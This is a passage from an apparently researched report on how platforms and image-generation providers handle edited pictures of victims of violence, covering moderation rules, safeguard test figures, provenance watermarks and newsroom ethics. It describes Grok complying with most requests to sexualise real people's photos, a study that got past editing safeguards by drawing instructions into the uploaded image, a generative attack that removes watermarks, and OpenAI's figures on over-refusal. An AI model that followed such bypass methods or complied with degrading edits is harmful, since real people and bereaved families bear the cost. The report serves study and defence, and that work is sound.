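Jackson's *YouTube review results in smear campaign remaining online* reports that Lord also said the policy covered denial of victimhood but not questions about someone's motives. That distinction is sensible in general, because people should be able to criticise how a survivor uses publicity. But one of the men said he didn't believe the blood, which is a claim about the injury. Richard Lancaster, the commission's lawyer, called the decision evidence of a "really serious deficiency" in YouTube's guidelines. The guidelines seem adequate as written, and the fault lies more in how YouTube applied them. The commission is due to report in December 2026, according to SBS News' *The antisemitism royal commission hearings are over. What happens now?* (2026).

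### New faces for the dead of Auschwitz

People who post AI pictures of Holocaust victims mostly present them as tributes. In May 2025 the Auschwitz museum complained about a Facebook page called "90's History", which copied names, dates and life stories from the museum's posts and illustrated them with AI portraits. One showed Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman who died in the camp and whose real photograph survives. The museum called the practice a "profound act of disrespect", according to PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025).

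Such pages do three things, and not all involve a real victim. Some alter a genuine photograph, as EDMO's *Holocaust for Sale* found by comparing posts with the museum's originals. Some attach a new face to a real name. Others invent the whole person, such as a violinist in Auschwitz whose picture spread in several languages before EBU Spotlight's *Auschwitz Memorial steps in over viral AI photo of violinist* pointed out that the violin had only three strings.

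Replacing a real person's face does the most direct damage. The Nazis murdered whole families, so a single photograph may be all that shows what someone looked like. A reader who sees the invented portrait first may never look for the real one. The false smiles on the S-21 portraits did the same harm, but replacing a face requires less skill and can reach far more people.

A picture of an invented victim doesn't misrepresent a real person or hurt their relatives, so the objection to it has to rest on harm to the historical record. In January 2026 some 40 German memorial sites, archives and museums warned in an open letter that fake pictures of prisoners blur the boundary between fact and fiction and could fuel Holocaust denial, according to Amateur Photographer's *Historians alarmed by fake AI Holocaust photos on Facebook*. Each time somebody exposes a fake, Holocaust deniers can suggest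 that the genuine photographs are fakes too. Nobody has measured how often this persuades anyone, but the experiment in which many British newspaper readers mistook a real agency photo for an AI image makes the worry more plausible.

Most historians accept invented Holocaust victims in film and fiction. A film has credits and actors, whereas these posts are presented as archive material. The motive is often money. eWeek's *AI-Generated Holocaust Images Flood Social Media, Causing Pain and Distorting History* (2025) describes networks that produce the pictures to drive traffic on Facebook. AAP's *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* found spam pages, most of them run from Pakistan, that had generated childhood pictures of Eddie Jaku, a well-known survivor. Only some of the pages' pictures carried an AI label.

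Platform rules fit these pictures badly because a sentimental portrait neither mocks the victim nor denies the crime, and it may praise their courage. Jewish News' *Facebook STILL hosting fake AI Holocaust images months after Meta alerted* reports that such pictures stayed online and drew millions of views long after the museum had reported the pages that posted them.

### Murdered children who describe their deaths

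In 2023 creators of true-crime videos began using AI to generate talking versions of murdered children. The videos appealed to viewers' emotions for profit and led directly to a new rule. In one widely viewed TikTok clip, an animated baby gave the name of a real victim, said her grandmother had locked her in an oven and asked viewers to follow the account. Denise Fergus, whose two-year-old son James Bulger was abducted and killed in England in 1993, called the videos of him "disgusting". Gizmodo quotes her as saying, "It is bringing a dead child back to life."

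YouTube announced that from 16 January 2024 it would penalise content that realistically simulated dead children, or victims of deadly or well-documented major violent events, describing their deaths or the violence they had suffered. YouTube's *Harassment & cyberbullying policies* now cover more people. They ban content that "realistically simulates deceased or abused individuals describing their death or violence experienced", regardless of the victim's age or how well known the crime is.

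Whether the rule applies depends on what the likeness is shown talking about. It would cover a video in which Good described the shooting seriously, but probably not the one in which she sings. A separate line in the policy, against "reveling in or mocking the death or serious injury" of an identifiable person, covers the song. That makes YouTube's decision to leave up all three of Mantzarlis's examples hard to understand. Another line forbids pasting a real person's photo over a film character who is murdered on screen.

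YouTube's ban on simulated testimony has no exception for families who agree. If Joaquin Oliver's parents posted a video in which his replica described the Parkland shooting, they would have to rely on the general exceptions for documentary, educational or artistic work or for content in the public interest, and YouTube's reviewers would decide whether one applied. Leaving out a family exception is defensible because it protects the dead when a relative would consent for money, but parents who campaign against gun violence may reasonably find it harsh.

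### Who may complain, and about what

The platforms' rules differ most in who has to complain before the platform acts. The table compares YouTube's and Meta's current rules with X's 2023 page on dead people and TikTok's 2024 rules, which TikTok has since revised.

| Platform | What it forbids | Whose complaint counts | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Mocking a death or serious injury; realistic replicas of victims describing the violence; denying that someone was a victim | Anyone's | Documentary, educational, scientific or artistic work; public interest |
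| X | Pictures from just before, during or after a death; gruesome pictures; pictures of the dead shared to mock them | The family's; anyone's if the picture is gruesome or shared sadistically | Newsworthy events, such as police shootings |
| Meta | Mocking a death; saying a victim is lying; derogatory sexualised edits; unwanted manipulated images of private people | Anyone's for most of these; the target's or a representative's for manipulated images | Posts that condemn the abuse; news value; people who died before 1900 |
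| TikTok | AI likenesses of private adults without permission, or of anyone under 18; fake crisis events | Anyone's; software also checks every upload | More latitude for public figures |

X's *Deceased individuals* (2023) continues the policy that Twitter introduced after Robin Williams's death. It covers pictures "taken" around the time of someone's death, which implies a camera. It would cover the edited photo of Good's body, which anyone could report because the edit mocked her, but not the edit that put a bikini on her old portrait. The exception for police shootings makes sense for genuine footage, which may be evidence against the police, but not for edits, and the page doesn't distinguish the two.

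X has also defended keeping genuine footage online. During the royal commission, Lancaster criticised X for arguing in Australian proceedings that videos showing some of the Bondi dead should stay up, and for submitting many pages of Holocaust images in support. X declined to take part in the commission.

TikTok's rules used to be the most protective of private victims. In March 2023 it banned synthetic media showing any real private person (*Integrity and Authenticity*, 2023). In 2024 it limited the ban on adults to likenesses used without their permission. Taken literally, that would still ban likenesses of any murdered private adult who had not agreed before death. In 2025 TikTok replaced another part of the section, on fake crisis events and public figures, with a general ban on AI content that misleads about matters of public importance or harms individuals, according to BusinessGhana's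 *TikTok's new guidelines add subtle changes*. New guidelines followed on 24 September 2026, and ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*, a machine-written summary, lists the same general ban. A general ban gives moderators more discretion but leaves bereaved families with less specific wording to cite.

Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* has the most detailed rules and the most complicated conditions. It protects everyone from claims that they are lying about being a victim, which covers Ostrovsky. It also protects people from posts that celebrate or mock their death. For adult public figures, however, this second protection applies only if they are "purposefully exposed" to the mockery, for example by a tag, which a dead person cannot notice. Meta's definition of a public figure includes people who receive substantial news coverage, so a victim could lose this protection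 because her killing became famous. To avoid that result, moderators would need to put her in Meta's separate category for people who become famous involuntarily.

Meta normally acts on "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults only after the person depicted reports it. An authorised representative can confirm that the picture is unwanted, even if the person has died, so a murdered man's parents can do this but his friends cannot. But many Holocaust victims have no surviving relatives, and a museum that keeps their photographs may not count as their representative.

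Meta now relies on user reports for more than this one rule. Kohn (2026) reports in *Content platforms grilled over online antisemitism* that after January 2025 Meta stopped searching proactively for much hateful content and left it up until somebody complained. Meta argues that automatic removal also deletes innocent posts, including ones that condemn abuse. That is a real problem, but relying on reports leaves grieving people to look for the pictures that hurt them.

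Reporting a post does not always get it removed. *Image of gender-based violence* (2024), by the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, describes a Facebook post that made fun of a photograph of an injured woman. The post broke Meta's existing rules, but an automatic system closed a report about it, and it stayed up for nearly two years.

The Oversight Board has been more permissive about real footage of killings. It ordered Meta to restore a video of an attack on a church in Nigeria behind a "disturbing content" warning. But in the Board's *New Decision Reveals Meta's Uneven Treatment of News Reporting*, about the assassination of a Mexican mayoral candidate, most members agreed that Meta should remove a post that directed people to an uncensored video of the killing and added no comment. Much like a newspaper editor, the Board asks whether a post informs people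 or only displays the death.

Meta told the Board in 2026 that its rule on manipulated imagery did not cover fabricated actions or conduct (Meta, *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner*, 2026). On that interpretation, the parents of a murdered man could complain about an edit that distorted his face, but not about one that left his face unchanged and showed him dancing at his own funeral. On 17 September 2026, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the campaigner's video up.

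## What do the makers of image tools forbid, and how well do their safeguards work?

The makers of image tools have rules on real people's likenesses, gore and deception, and an edited picture of a victim can break any of them. YouTube's harassment policy mentions victims as a group, but OpenAI's usage rules and Adobe's policy on violence do not. In the companies' own tests, their filters stop most pictures that plainly break the rules. The filters work much less well when the harm depends on who is in the photo, because the provider usually doesn't know.

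### Whose photo may a user edit?

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid people to use someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A user may therefore turn a neighbour into a cartoon without asking, but needs consent to make a realistic photo of the neighbour in handcuffs. The policies also forbid harassment and non-consensual intimate pictures, even if nobody would mistake them for real. Law-enforcement uses need OpenAI's approval, so a sheriff's office would break the rules if it used ChatGPT to sharpen a suspect's face without that approval.

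OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, a help page from July 2025, barred users from editing a picture of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. Part of the page is out of date because it covers the feed of the Sora video app, which OpenAI closed in April 2026. The November usage policies don't repeat the consent requirement, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still intends to apply it.

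Read literally, the July 2025 rule forbids a user to brighten a wedding photo without every guest's explicit consent. The rule is even less suited to the dead, who can't consent. A daughter who repairs a tear in her murdered father's portrait breaks it just as a stranger who adds a party hat does. The November 2026 wording is better for the daughter, since a repaired print on her own wall wouldn't confuse anyone.

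But the newer rule still depends on the consent of the person depicted, and OpenAI doesn't say who can give it after a death. If nobody can, the rule forbids every lifelike alteration of a dead person's photo that might pass for real, even one the whole family wants. If the requirement ends at death, a stranger may make the same picture unless it amounts to harassment or deceit. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported that OpenAI had let estates ask for a dead person's likeness to be excluded from Sora, but the usage policies don't extend that option to photo editing.

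Sora also had a consent step that ChatGPT's written rules lack. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, users who wanted to make a video from a photo of people had to attest that those people had consented. A user could get past this step by lying, but someone whose brother had been killed could not honestly say that he had consented. The step therefore worked against the people most likely to have a good reason for making such a video.

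Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbids impersonating an individual, "living or dead", without explicit disclosure and in order to deceive. This would cover an invented confession by a victim, posted as genuine, but not an openly mocking video, which would have to fall under Google's separate ban on harassment and insults.

xAI's acceptable use policy, as it stood in 2025, listed violations of a person's privacy or right of publicity among the illegal activities that users must avoid, along with pornographic depictions of people. Tying the rule to the law gives private victims little, because in most places those rights end at death or pass only to the heirs of the famous.

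### Gore and news pictures

OpenAI publishes a separate document, the Model Spec, describing how it wants its models to behave. By June 2026 its guidance was that ChatGPT should not generate extreme gore except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other appropriate contexts. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, including minimising harm.

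The reorganisation seems to have changed the layout more than the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the absolute prohibitions unchanged. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. Photos of victims are mostly difficult cases. The Model Spec also describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

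The exception for news makes sense when ChatGPT describes a massacre or illustrates a history lesson. It is less clear what the exception should allow when a user uploads a photo. A journalist could rely on it to have the model cover a wound, but someone else could use it to add a wound to a politician's portrait by claiming the result is news.

The content policy of Adobe, which makes Photoshop and the Firefly image models, defines gore in unusual detail. Mild gore means minimal blood and no bodies, moderate gore includes surface wounds and a lot of blood on skin or clothing, and graphic gore includes extensive wounds or dead bodies shown with some realism, whether or not the scene is fictional. An image of Arsen Ostrovsky being interviewed at Bondi Beach in a bandage and a bloodstained shirt would probably count as moderate.

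Adobe's policy for content published on its services bans graphic gore where anyone can see it. It makes exceptions for documentary, educational, artistic and newsworthy material, and says the kind of picture can significantly change its judgment. Its shorter guidelines for generative tools ban graphic violence and gore outright. A war photographer can therefore show a picture of a body on an Adobe site, behind a warning, but may not ask Firefly to make one. The two policies thus treat existing photos differently from newly generated pictures, although Adobe doesn't give that distinction as its reason.

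Midjourney, a subscription image service, is even stricter. Its community guidelines have defined gore to include severed limbs, blood and pictures of somebody being shot or bombed, with no general exception for news, so users can't generate the scene of a killing even to document it.

In August 2025 Reuters published examples from leaked internal standards for Meta's AI. The standards allowed it to show adults, even elderly ones, being punched or kicked. It could fulfill a request for a picture of someone hurting an old man as long as the picture showed no death or gore. That limit may work for invented people, but it has little effect for photos of real victims, because a picture that shows a victim smiling and blaming herself for her death contains no gore.

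### What xAI changed in Grok

The bikini edits of January 2026 forced xAI to add a rule that most of its competitors already had. Paying users could still make these edits after the restrictions of 9 January. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account on its platform would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would block such pictures where they are illegal.

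xAI's clothing restriction would have stopped both bikini edits of Renée Good. It would not have stopped the fountain picture of the woman whom users mistook for her, because it did not cover injuries or requests to "unmask" the agent. xAI was responding to a scandal that involved far more living women than dead ones.

The new restriction also did not work everywhere. Later in January, nine Reuters reporters uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and their colleagues and asked the Grok chatbot for sexualised versions, often stating that the person had not consented or would be humiliated. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in one round of tests and 29 of 43 in a later one. Grok's public account on X had by then become more restrained, which suggests that xAI tightened the safeguards on publicly visible images before those on the chatbot.

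The reporters gave the same or very similar requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. The test was small and journalists chose the wording, but the results make it hard to argue that Grok complied because refusing to undress a real person is technically difficult.

### Models that anyone can download

The makers of open-weight models can hardly enforce their rules. Black Forest Labs, a German company, released an editing model called FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] in June 2025. Its licence requires anyone who uses the model to filter unlawful content or review the output by hand. A company that runs the model as a service has a reason to comply because it can be sued, but the licence relies on people who run it at home to police their own use.

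Alibaba released Qwen-Image-Edit, an open image-editing model, in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what the model is used for. The only rules on editing a victim's photo with it are therefore the law and the rules of the platform where the picture appears.

Makers can take steps before release, such as removing gore from the training pictures, but others can put it back. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models tuned to reproduce particular individuals, 96% of whom were women. As few as 20 pictures were enough to tune one. Editing models need only one picture and no tuning, so such counts understate what a stranger can now do with a single portrait from a memorial page.

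Rules for hosted services still have some use. The bikini edits of Good appeared within hours because users could ask for them in a reply on X, without installing any software. Most people who make cruel pictures on impulse probably won't set up a model on their own computer, though someone with a grudge against a family might.

### From the request to the finished picture

OpenAI has published more about its safeguards than the other companies, and the September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes four checks. According to OpenAI, a language model first reads the request and refuses it if it breaks the policy, before the image model runs. This check would refuse "Put this dead woman in a bikini" but allow "Make him smile", whether the man is a groom or a prisoner of the Khmer Rouge.

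A different model then examines the uploaded picture. OpenAI calls it a safety reasoning model, meaning it takes in both text and images and works through the policy before making a decision. It can block a photo of a mutilated body, but a school portrait of a murdered girl contains nothing objectionable for it to detect.

OpenAI's description of the September safeguards includes a third check, which examines the picture and the request together and is meant to catch malicious edits. The two can be harmful together even when each is harmless alone, as with a portrait and the request "Add a hole in the forehead," which would be reasonable for a picture of a pumpkin. The April 2026 card for the previous version described checks on text and images but did not mention this combined check.

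Last, the safety model checks the finished picture before the user sees it. This catches violations that the user never asked for and those hidden in innocent wording. The model can recognise a realistic corpse, but it can't detect that an edit removed a bandage unless it also compares the result with the upload.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports how much each check adds in two versions of the product. In standard mode the model draws immediately, and in thinking mode it first reasons about the request and can search the web. OpenAI used prompts written to produce forbidden pictures, had a separate grader judge every picture by the consensus of ten judgments, and counted how many of the forbidden ones the checks would have caught.

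| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, the prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| The image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| At least one of them caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The image check caught most of the bad pictures, and in standard mode the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 that the image check missed. The checks look worse in thinking mode, where one bad picture in eight got past both. OpenAI says the thinking model turns many bad requests into harmless pictures by itself, so fewer violations reach the checks. Those that do are presumably the least obvious. Bad pictures that got past both checks made up about 0.9% of all pictures generated in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode.

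### What the September figures can and can't show

OpenAI published test results by type of content for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which comes in two models called Sunburst and Flare. In the violence and gore category, Sunburst produced a violating picture that the user would have seen for 0.64% of the test prompts, compared with 1.93% for both Flare and the older Images 2.0. Sunburst produced a safe picture for 83.1% of the prompts, and the checks blocked 16.3%.

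The published percentages are consistent with a set of 467 prompts, in which three violating pictures got through with Sunburst and nine with Flare. A difference of six pictures could easily be due to chance, and OpenAI reports that no difference in the share of unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant.

The results also don't show how often ChatGPT makes gory pictures, because the test prompts were all attempts to break the rules, while nearly everybody who uses ChatGPT asks for something harmless. People create 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), but multiplying that by 0.64% would not give the number of violent ones. OpenAI makes the same point about its test.

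The larger problem for pictures of real victims is that the grader applies OpenAI's policy, so a picture the policy allows counts as safe however much it hurts a family. Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people are grouped with religious satire, attempts to trick the safeguards and several other things in a category called "Other", where 1.64% of prompts got through with Sunburst and 1.53% with Flare. These combined figures don't show how the system handles a photo of an identifiable person whom a user wants to show dead.

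A fixed set of test prompts also fails to capture how people adapt their requests to get a forbidden picture. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026), an independent study of image-editing models, put the harmful instruction into the uploaded picture as arrows, marks or written words, and kept the typed request innocent. The attack succeeded up to 80.9% of the time against Google's Nano Banana Pro and up to 70.1% against OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. The researchers chose prompts that suited their method, and OpenAI has replaced that model several times since. But drawing on the picture is becoming a normal way to give instructions. OpenAI's November 2026 release added editing guided by a user's markup, so its safeguards now have to check drawn marks as carefully as typed text.

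### What happens when the filters get stricter

A provider can always let fewer prohibited pictures through by refusing more requests, but it will then also refuse some requests that its own policy allows, which is called over-refusal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published when ChatGPT got its first built-in image generator, measured both kinds of error on the same conversations, which shows the trade-off between them.

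OpenAI tested its safeguards against violent, abusive and hateful pictures on 1,266 examples from people it had asked to attack the system. With filters on the request and the finished picture, the system scored 0.914 on avoiding violations and 0.917 on not refusing acceptable requests. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse before requesting a picture from the generator, the first score rose to 0.952 and the second fell to 0.795.

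The extra layer cut violations from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised over-refusals from 8.3% to 20.5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the errors are. A gory fake image of a murder victim reaching her parents is worse than a novelist being refused an illustration. Refusing to remove the blood from a hospital patient's photo before he sends it to his children falls somewhere in between.

OpenAI's figures for everyday use look much better. On text prompts that imitated real use, the system scored 0.996 on avoiding over-refusal without the chat model's refusals and 0.993 with them. Most requests don't come close to breaking a rule, so most users would never notice over-refusal. But those prompts included no uploaded photos, and an average over all users is weak evidence of how strict rules on violence affect the few who upload a picture of an injury for a good reason.

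When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's new image generator in March 2025, it did not allow users to edit photos of real children. To enforce this, it used software that sorted uploads into adults, children and pictures without a realistic person, and tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. The software recognised 97% of the children in a test set, but one in five of the pictures it labelled as a child did not show one. The ban covered both degrading edits to a photo of a murdered child and repairs to the photo by the child's parents.

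Both 2026 system cards report how many prohibited images got past the safeguards, but neither reports how often the tools refused acceptable requests. A company that publishes only one of these two errors will find it easier to reduce that one.

### Why a filter doesn't know that somebody was killed yesterday

All these checks examine only the request and the pictures, and neither would show that the woman in a holiday snapshot died in a shooting yesterday. A provider could find out by recognising her face or searching the news, but either method would have bigger drawbacks than it seems.

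Take face recognition. Suppose a provider kept a gallery of 20,000 recent victims and compared every uploaded face with all of them. Suppose also that the software confuses two different people once in a million comparisons. The chance that an ordinary upload matches at least one victim by mistake is then

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^20,000 ≈ 2%

If only 1% of OpenAI's 4 billion weekly pictures start from a photo of a person, a face-matching check would process 40 million faces and raise about 800,000 false alarms a week. Requiring a closer match would reduce the false alarms but miss more real victims, especially in pictures from a bystander's phone, where the face is small and blurred.

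The gallery is also a problem because somebody would have to collect the faces of murdered people, many of them private individuals, who cannot consent. OpenAI forbids its customers to build facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. Searching images for victims would also mean scanning the faces of living people, which brings in laws on biometric data. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims that it had captured people's face data without permission.

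A news search is less intrusive if the user types a name. ChatGPT's thinking mode can already search the web while it works on a picture, so it could learn within seconds that a named person had been shot. But a user with a photo doesn't need to type a name, and searching by picture means sending a private photo to another service. Search results are also least reliable soon after a killing, when they matter most. In the hours after Good's death, users mistook another woman for her, and a system that trusted their posts would have protected the wrong person. A search could also miss the many killings that never get more than a paragraph in a local paper.

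Correctly matching a photo to a victim doesn't settle how the provider should respond, because the provider still doesn't know who is making the request. Requests about a famous case may come mostly from strangers, but the people who have a portrait of an unknown victim to upload are mostly relatives and friends. In those cases, a filter that blocks victims' faces would mainly block the bereaved while they are choosing a picture for the funeral.

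The wording of a request is easier to check, but it can mislead. A father who asks for a scratch to be removed from a photo of his son may explain that the son was murdered last week, while a troll has no reason to mention the death. If the system treats that explanation as a warning sign, it penalizes people for being honest, and they will soon learn to leave it out.

Some rules avoid the problem because they apply whether the person is alive or dead. A ban on undressing real people is one, and a ban on adding fatal injuries to a photo of any identifiable person would be another. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI companies face allegations of prioritising profits over effective rightsholder-oriented guardrails* describes a woman who received AI-generated pictures of herself hanging from a noose and screaming while on fire. A check that blocked such images without needing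 to know who she was would have protected her. It would not stop someone from making a dead man smile or sing, or from giving him a new face.

OpenAI acknowledged in a March 2025 addendum that many kinds of abuse depend on context, and that users might bully someone in ways only the target would understand. It invited people to report such cases, but when the target is dead, someone else has to notice the abuse.

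### What a watermark can prove

Even if a provider can't judge what a picture will do, it can mark where the picture came from. OpenAI's pictures carry two kinds of provenance data, which records how a picture was made or changed. The first is metadata, a signed record attached to the file that follows an industry standard called C2PA. Anyone with the right software can check which tool issued the record and whether somebody has since tampered with it or the picture. The second is Google's SynthID, an invisible watermark that makes slight changes to the pixels that a detector can find.

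The metadata is more informative because it can name the tool and list the steps of an edit, but it is also much easier to lose. A screenshot doesn't preserve it, and many platforms delete it when a user uploads a picture. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with C2PA metadata to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial.

A watermark in the pixels survives a screenshot and usually some cropping and compression, but it can be removed. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, a 2024 paper, describes a general attack in which software adds noise to a marked picture and has a generative model rebuild it. The new picture looks almost the same but no longer has the watermark. Users of some open models can more easily switch the watermark off. In the first public code for Stable Diffusion, they could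 do so by deleting a line.

In practice, few people remove the watermark. The sharpened frame of Alex Pretti, the fake image of a make-up artist at Bondi Beach and the invented portraits of the two Cleveland officers all still carried one when fact-checkers examined them, and in each case it helped settle the argument. These cases are the best evidence that provenance data works, but they include only fakes that fact-checkers exposed, and fakes whose watermarks were removed are less likely to be among them.

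OpenAI can also trace videos by a method that doesn't depend on marks. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes internal search tools, built on a system for ChatGPT's pictures, that could trace a video back to Sora by comparing it with the company's own output. Removing a file's metadata doesn't affect such a search, but only OpenAI can run it, so a bereaved family would have to persuade the company to look.

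Even an intact watermark shows only that an AI tool handled the picture, not what the tool changed. If a journalist used ChatGPT to blur a child's face in a real photograph of a killing, the photograph would carry the same SynthID mark as a generated image of a killing that never happened. Someone who wants to deny the killing could then run the detector and truthfully report that it found an AI watermark. Journalists can avoid this by covering the face with ordinary software, or by keeping the original and publishing its details.

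A missing watermark proves little, because the picture may be genuine, somebody may have removed the mark, or the model may never have added one. Some Leica, Sony and Nikon cameras can digitally sign a photograph as they take it, which lets the photographer show that it is real. But bystanders with phones take most of the footage of shootings, and few of them have considered signatures before they start filming.

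## Which newsroom norms carry over to image-editing models?

Newsroom rules rely on things a provider may not have, such as an original photograph for comparison or an editor who can phone the family. Nine norms recur in the press codes and rulings on pictures of victims. A provider can adopt some of them almost unchanged, but others make little sense for a company that publishes nothing. The verdicts on the norms are the author's own, as are the answers to the eight requests at the end, except where a company's policy already gives an answer.

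### Authenticity, necessity and public interest

In a newsroom, a picture is authentic if it records what its caption says it records. This norm depends on there being an original photograph and on readers taking the printed copy as evidence. An image-editing model always produces a new picture, so a provider that adopted the news agencies' ban on alteration could not offer editing at all.

The reason for the ban does carry over. Editors forbid alteration because it deceives readers, and a model's output deceives people mainly when they mistake it for a photograph. The Editors' Code, which IPSO (2026) enforces, lets the press campaign but requires it to distinguish comment and conjecture from fact. A provider can make the same distinction by using a drawn style or a visible label, and can refuse requests where people would take invented detail as evidence of who did what. OpenAI already has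 a rule of this sort, which bans using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could "confuse authenticity". But that rule protects the person depicted, and it might not cover a model adding a pistol when somebody asks it to sharpen a blurred hand.

The norm of necessity is harder to apply to image models. Kent's *Sensational and Gory Material* advises newsrooms to discuss a disturbing picture before publication and to have a clear reason for showing it or holding it back. WITNESS Media Lab's *Ethical Wednesdays*, written for people who handle footage of human rights abuses, lists questions for such a discussion, including why the video is newsworthy and what the alternatives are. These questions assume an audience, but most users of an image model have none and owe nobody a reason. A provider that demanded one would have to question people making harmless images, such as birthday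 cards, and those with the worst motives would probably have a good answer ready.

Necessity therefore doesn't work as a condition for using the tool. The model can still consider whether the user's purpose requires this person's real face or a photographic look. Someone making a poster about knife crime, for example, rarely needs to show a real victim.

Public interest can justify a newspaper in publishing a picture that hurts people. Under the code that IPSO enforces, the public interest includes exposing crime and protecting the public from being misled. An editor who relies on it must show that they reasonably believed publication would serve the public interest and be proportionate to it, and must explain how they reached that decision at the time. Invented detail can't meet this test because it doesn't inform the public of anything true. A user who wants a bloodier version of a real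 killing "to show people what happened" therefore has no public-interest argument, even if they are sincere.

The argument does hold for concealment and for comment. Under the code, there is a public interest in freedom of expression itself, so a cartoonist has a defence even without revealing any fact.

### Dignity and the family

The norm of respecting victims' dignity carries over best because it requires the least outside knowledge. A photo editor judges dignity largely by looking at the picture, and a provider's software can examine both the picture and the editing instruction. For example, the software can detect a request to undress a woman without knowing that she is dead.

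Such a rule would now fit within OpenAI's Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "care", one of the five values, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. Mowshowitz regrets that the same revision cut back passages on kindness and loving humanity as if they were matters of style. Both versions leave the model to work out which edits are degrading, and some degrading edits look friendly. Adding a smile, for example, is insulting only for certain people, such as victims of violence, and the model may not know who they are.

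Getting a family's consent requires knowing who the victim is, finding the relatives and having time to wait. Northeastern Global News' *War is about suffering and death* describes the usual newsroom protocol as getting consent from the people directly affected or, if the subject has died, waiting until the next of kin know. An image-generation provider can ask users to declare that they have permission, as OpenAI did when people uploaded photos of family and friends to its Sora video app, but it has no practical way to check. According to The Cambodia Daily, VICE's article on Matt Loughrey, who edited photos of Khmer Rouge prisoners to make them smile, suggested that relatives had asked for the changes. A tool that accepted such a claim would have produced the same pictures.

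Living people could have much better protection than the dead. According to OpenAI, Sora let them register a reusable likeness, choose who could use it, see every video that included it, even drafts, and withdraw permission at any time. This consent depends on the person watching how others use their likeness. The dead can't watch or change their minds, so a relative's permission has to cover uses that nobody has thought of yet.

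For these reasons, a provider should require family consent for a realistic picture or video that shows a dead person doing or saying something new. For other edits of a dead person's photo, it should not require consent but should let relatives object afterwards.

The duty to tell relatives first is the newsroom norm that fits a provider least. Brewer (2012), who founded the training site Media Helping Media, argued that a newsroom that waits until families have been told of a death at home must also wait when a killing happens thousands of miles away. That is sound advice for newsrooms and platforms, because a family could learn of the death from what they publish. A provider usually returns the edited picture to someone who already has the photo, and it doesn't know that anyone has died.

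One part of the norm is still useful. Suppose a user names a private person who died violently that morning and asks for a tribute portrait. A model that searches the web may find reports of the death but still won't have a likeness to work from, so it will invent a face, as an image tool did for two police officers killed near Middlesbrough. The model could explain this and suggest waiting for the family or the police to release a photograph.

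### Milder versions, warnings and the editor who answers

Editors can look for the least graphic version because they often have several real photographs to choose from. Nieman Reports' *How Newsrooms Handle Graphic Images of Violence* notes that some pictures of Alan Kurdi showed him face down on the beach and others showed a policeman cradling him. *Libération* in France drew criticism for printing none of them. *Bild* in Germany received so many complaints for printing one that it removed all images from its 8 September 2015 issue in protest.

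A model can make any scene gentler, but the result is false, so the norm has to work differently for photographs and drawings. In a real photograph, the model should visibly cover the wound or crop it out rather than paint healthy skin over it. In a drawing, which nobody expects to be a record, the model can default to the mildest version that serves the purpose.

Newsroom warnings are meant for people who have not yet seen a picture, so they achieve little for someone who uploads a photo to an image-editing model and has normally seen it already. When *The New York Times* published Lynsey Addario's photograph of civilians killed near Kyiv in March 2022, its editors put a warning on social media but not on the paper's website or in print, because they reasoned that people who go there have generally chosen to read the news, according to PetaPixel's *How Journalists Decide Which Sensitive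 War Photos Get Published* (2022).

An edited image may still be shared beyond the person who requested it, and in that case a news agency is a better comparison for the provider than a newspaper. Poynter (2023) reported that the AP flags graphic videos for its client newsrooms and lets them make their own decisions, but is stricter with material that goes straight to the public. A provider could likewise record in the metadata that an image is graphic, so that platforms can blur it or add a warning. This would be easy to do, but the benefit would be modest because platforms often strip out metadata and warnings have done little to reduce distress in experiments.

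Accountability requires that a particular person decided to publish. When the New York *Daily News* painted out a bombing victim's wound in 2013, its spokesperson first said that the paper did not comment on editorial decisions. The paper later defended the edit. Beaujon mocked that defence in *A critical appreciation of New York Post, Daily News statements*, but it at least gave readers a reason they could dispute. VICE (2021) apologised to the families of the Khmer Rouge victims and said it had begun contacting community groups privately.

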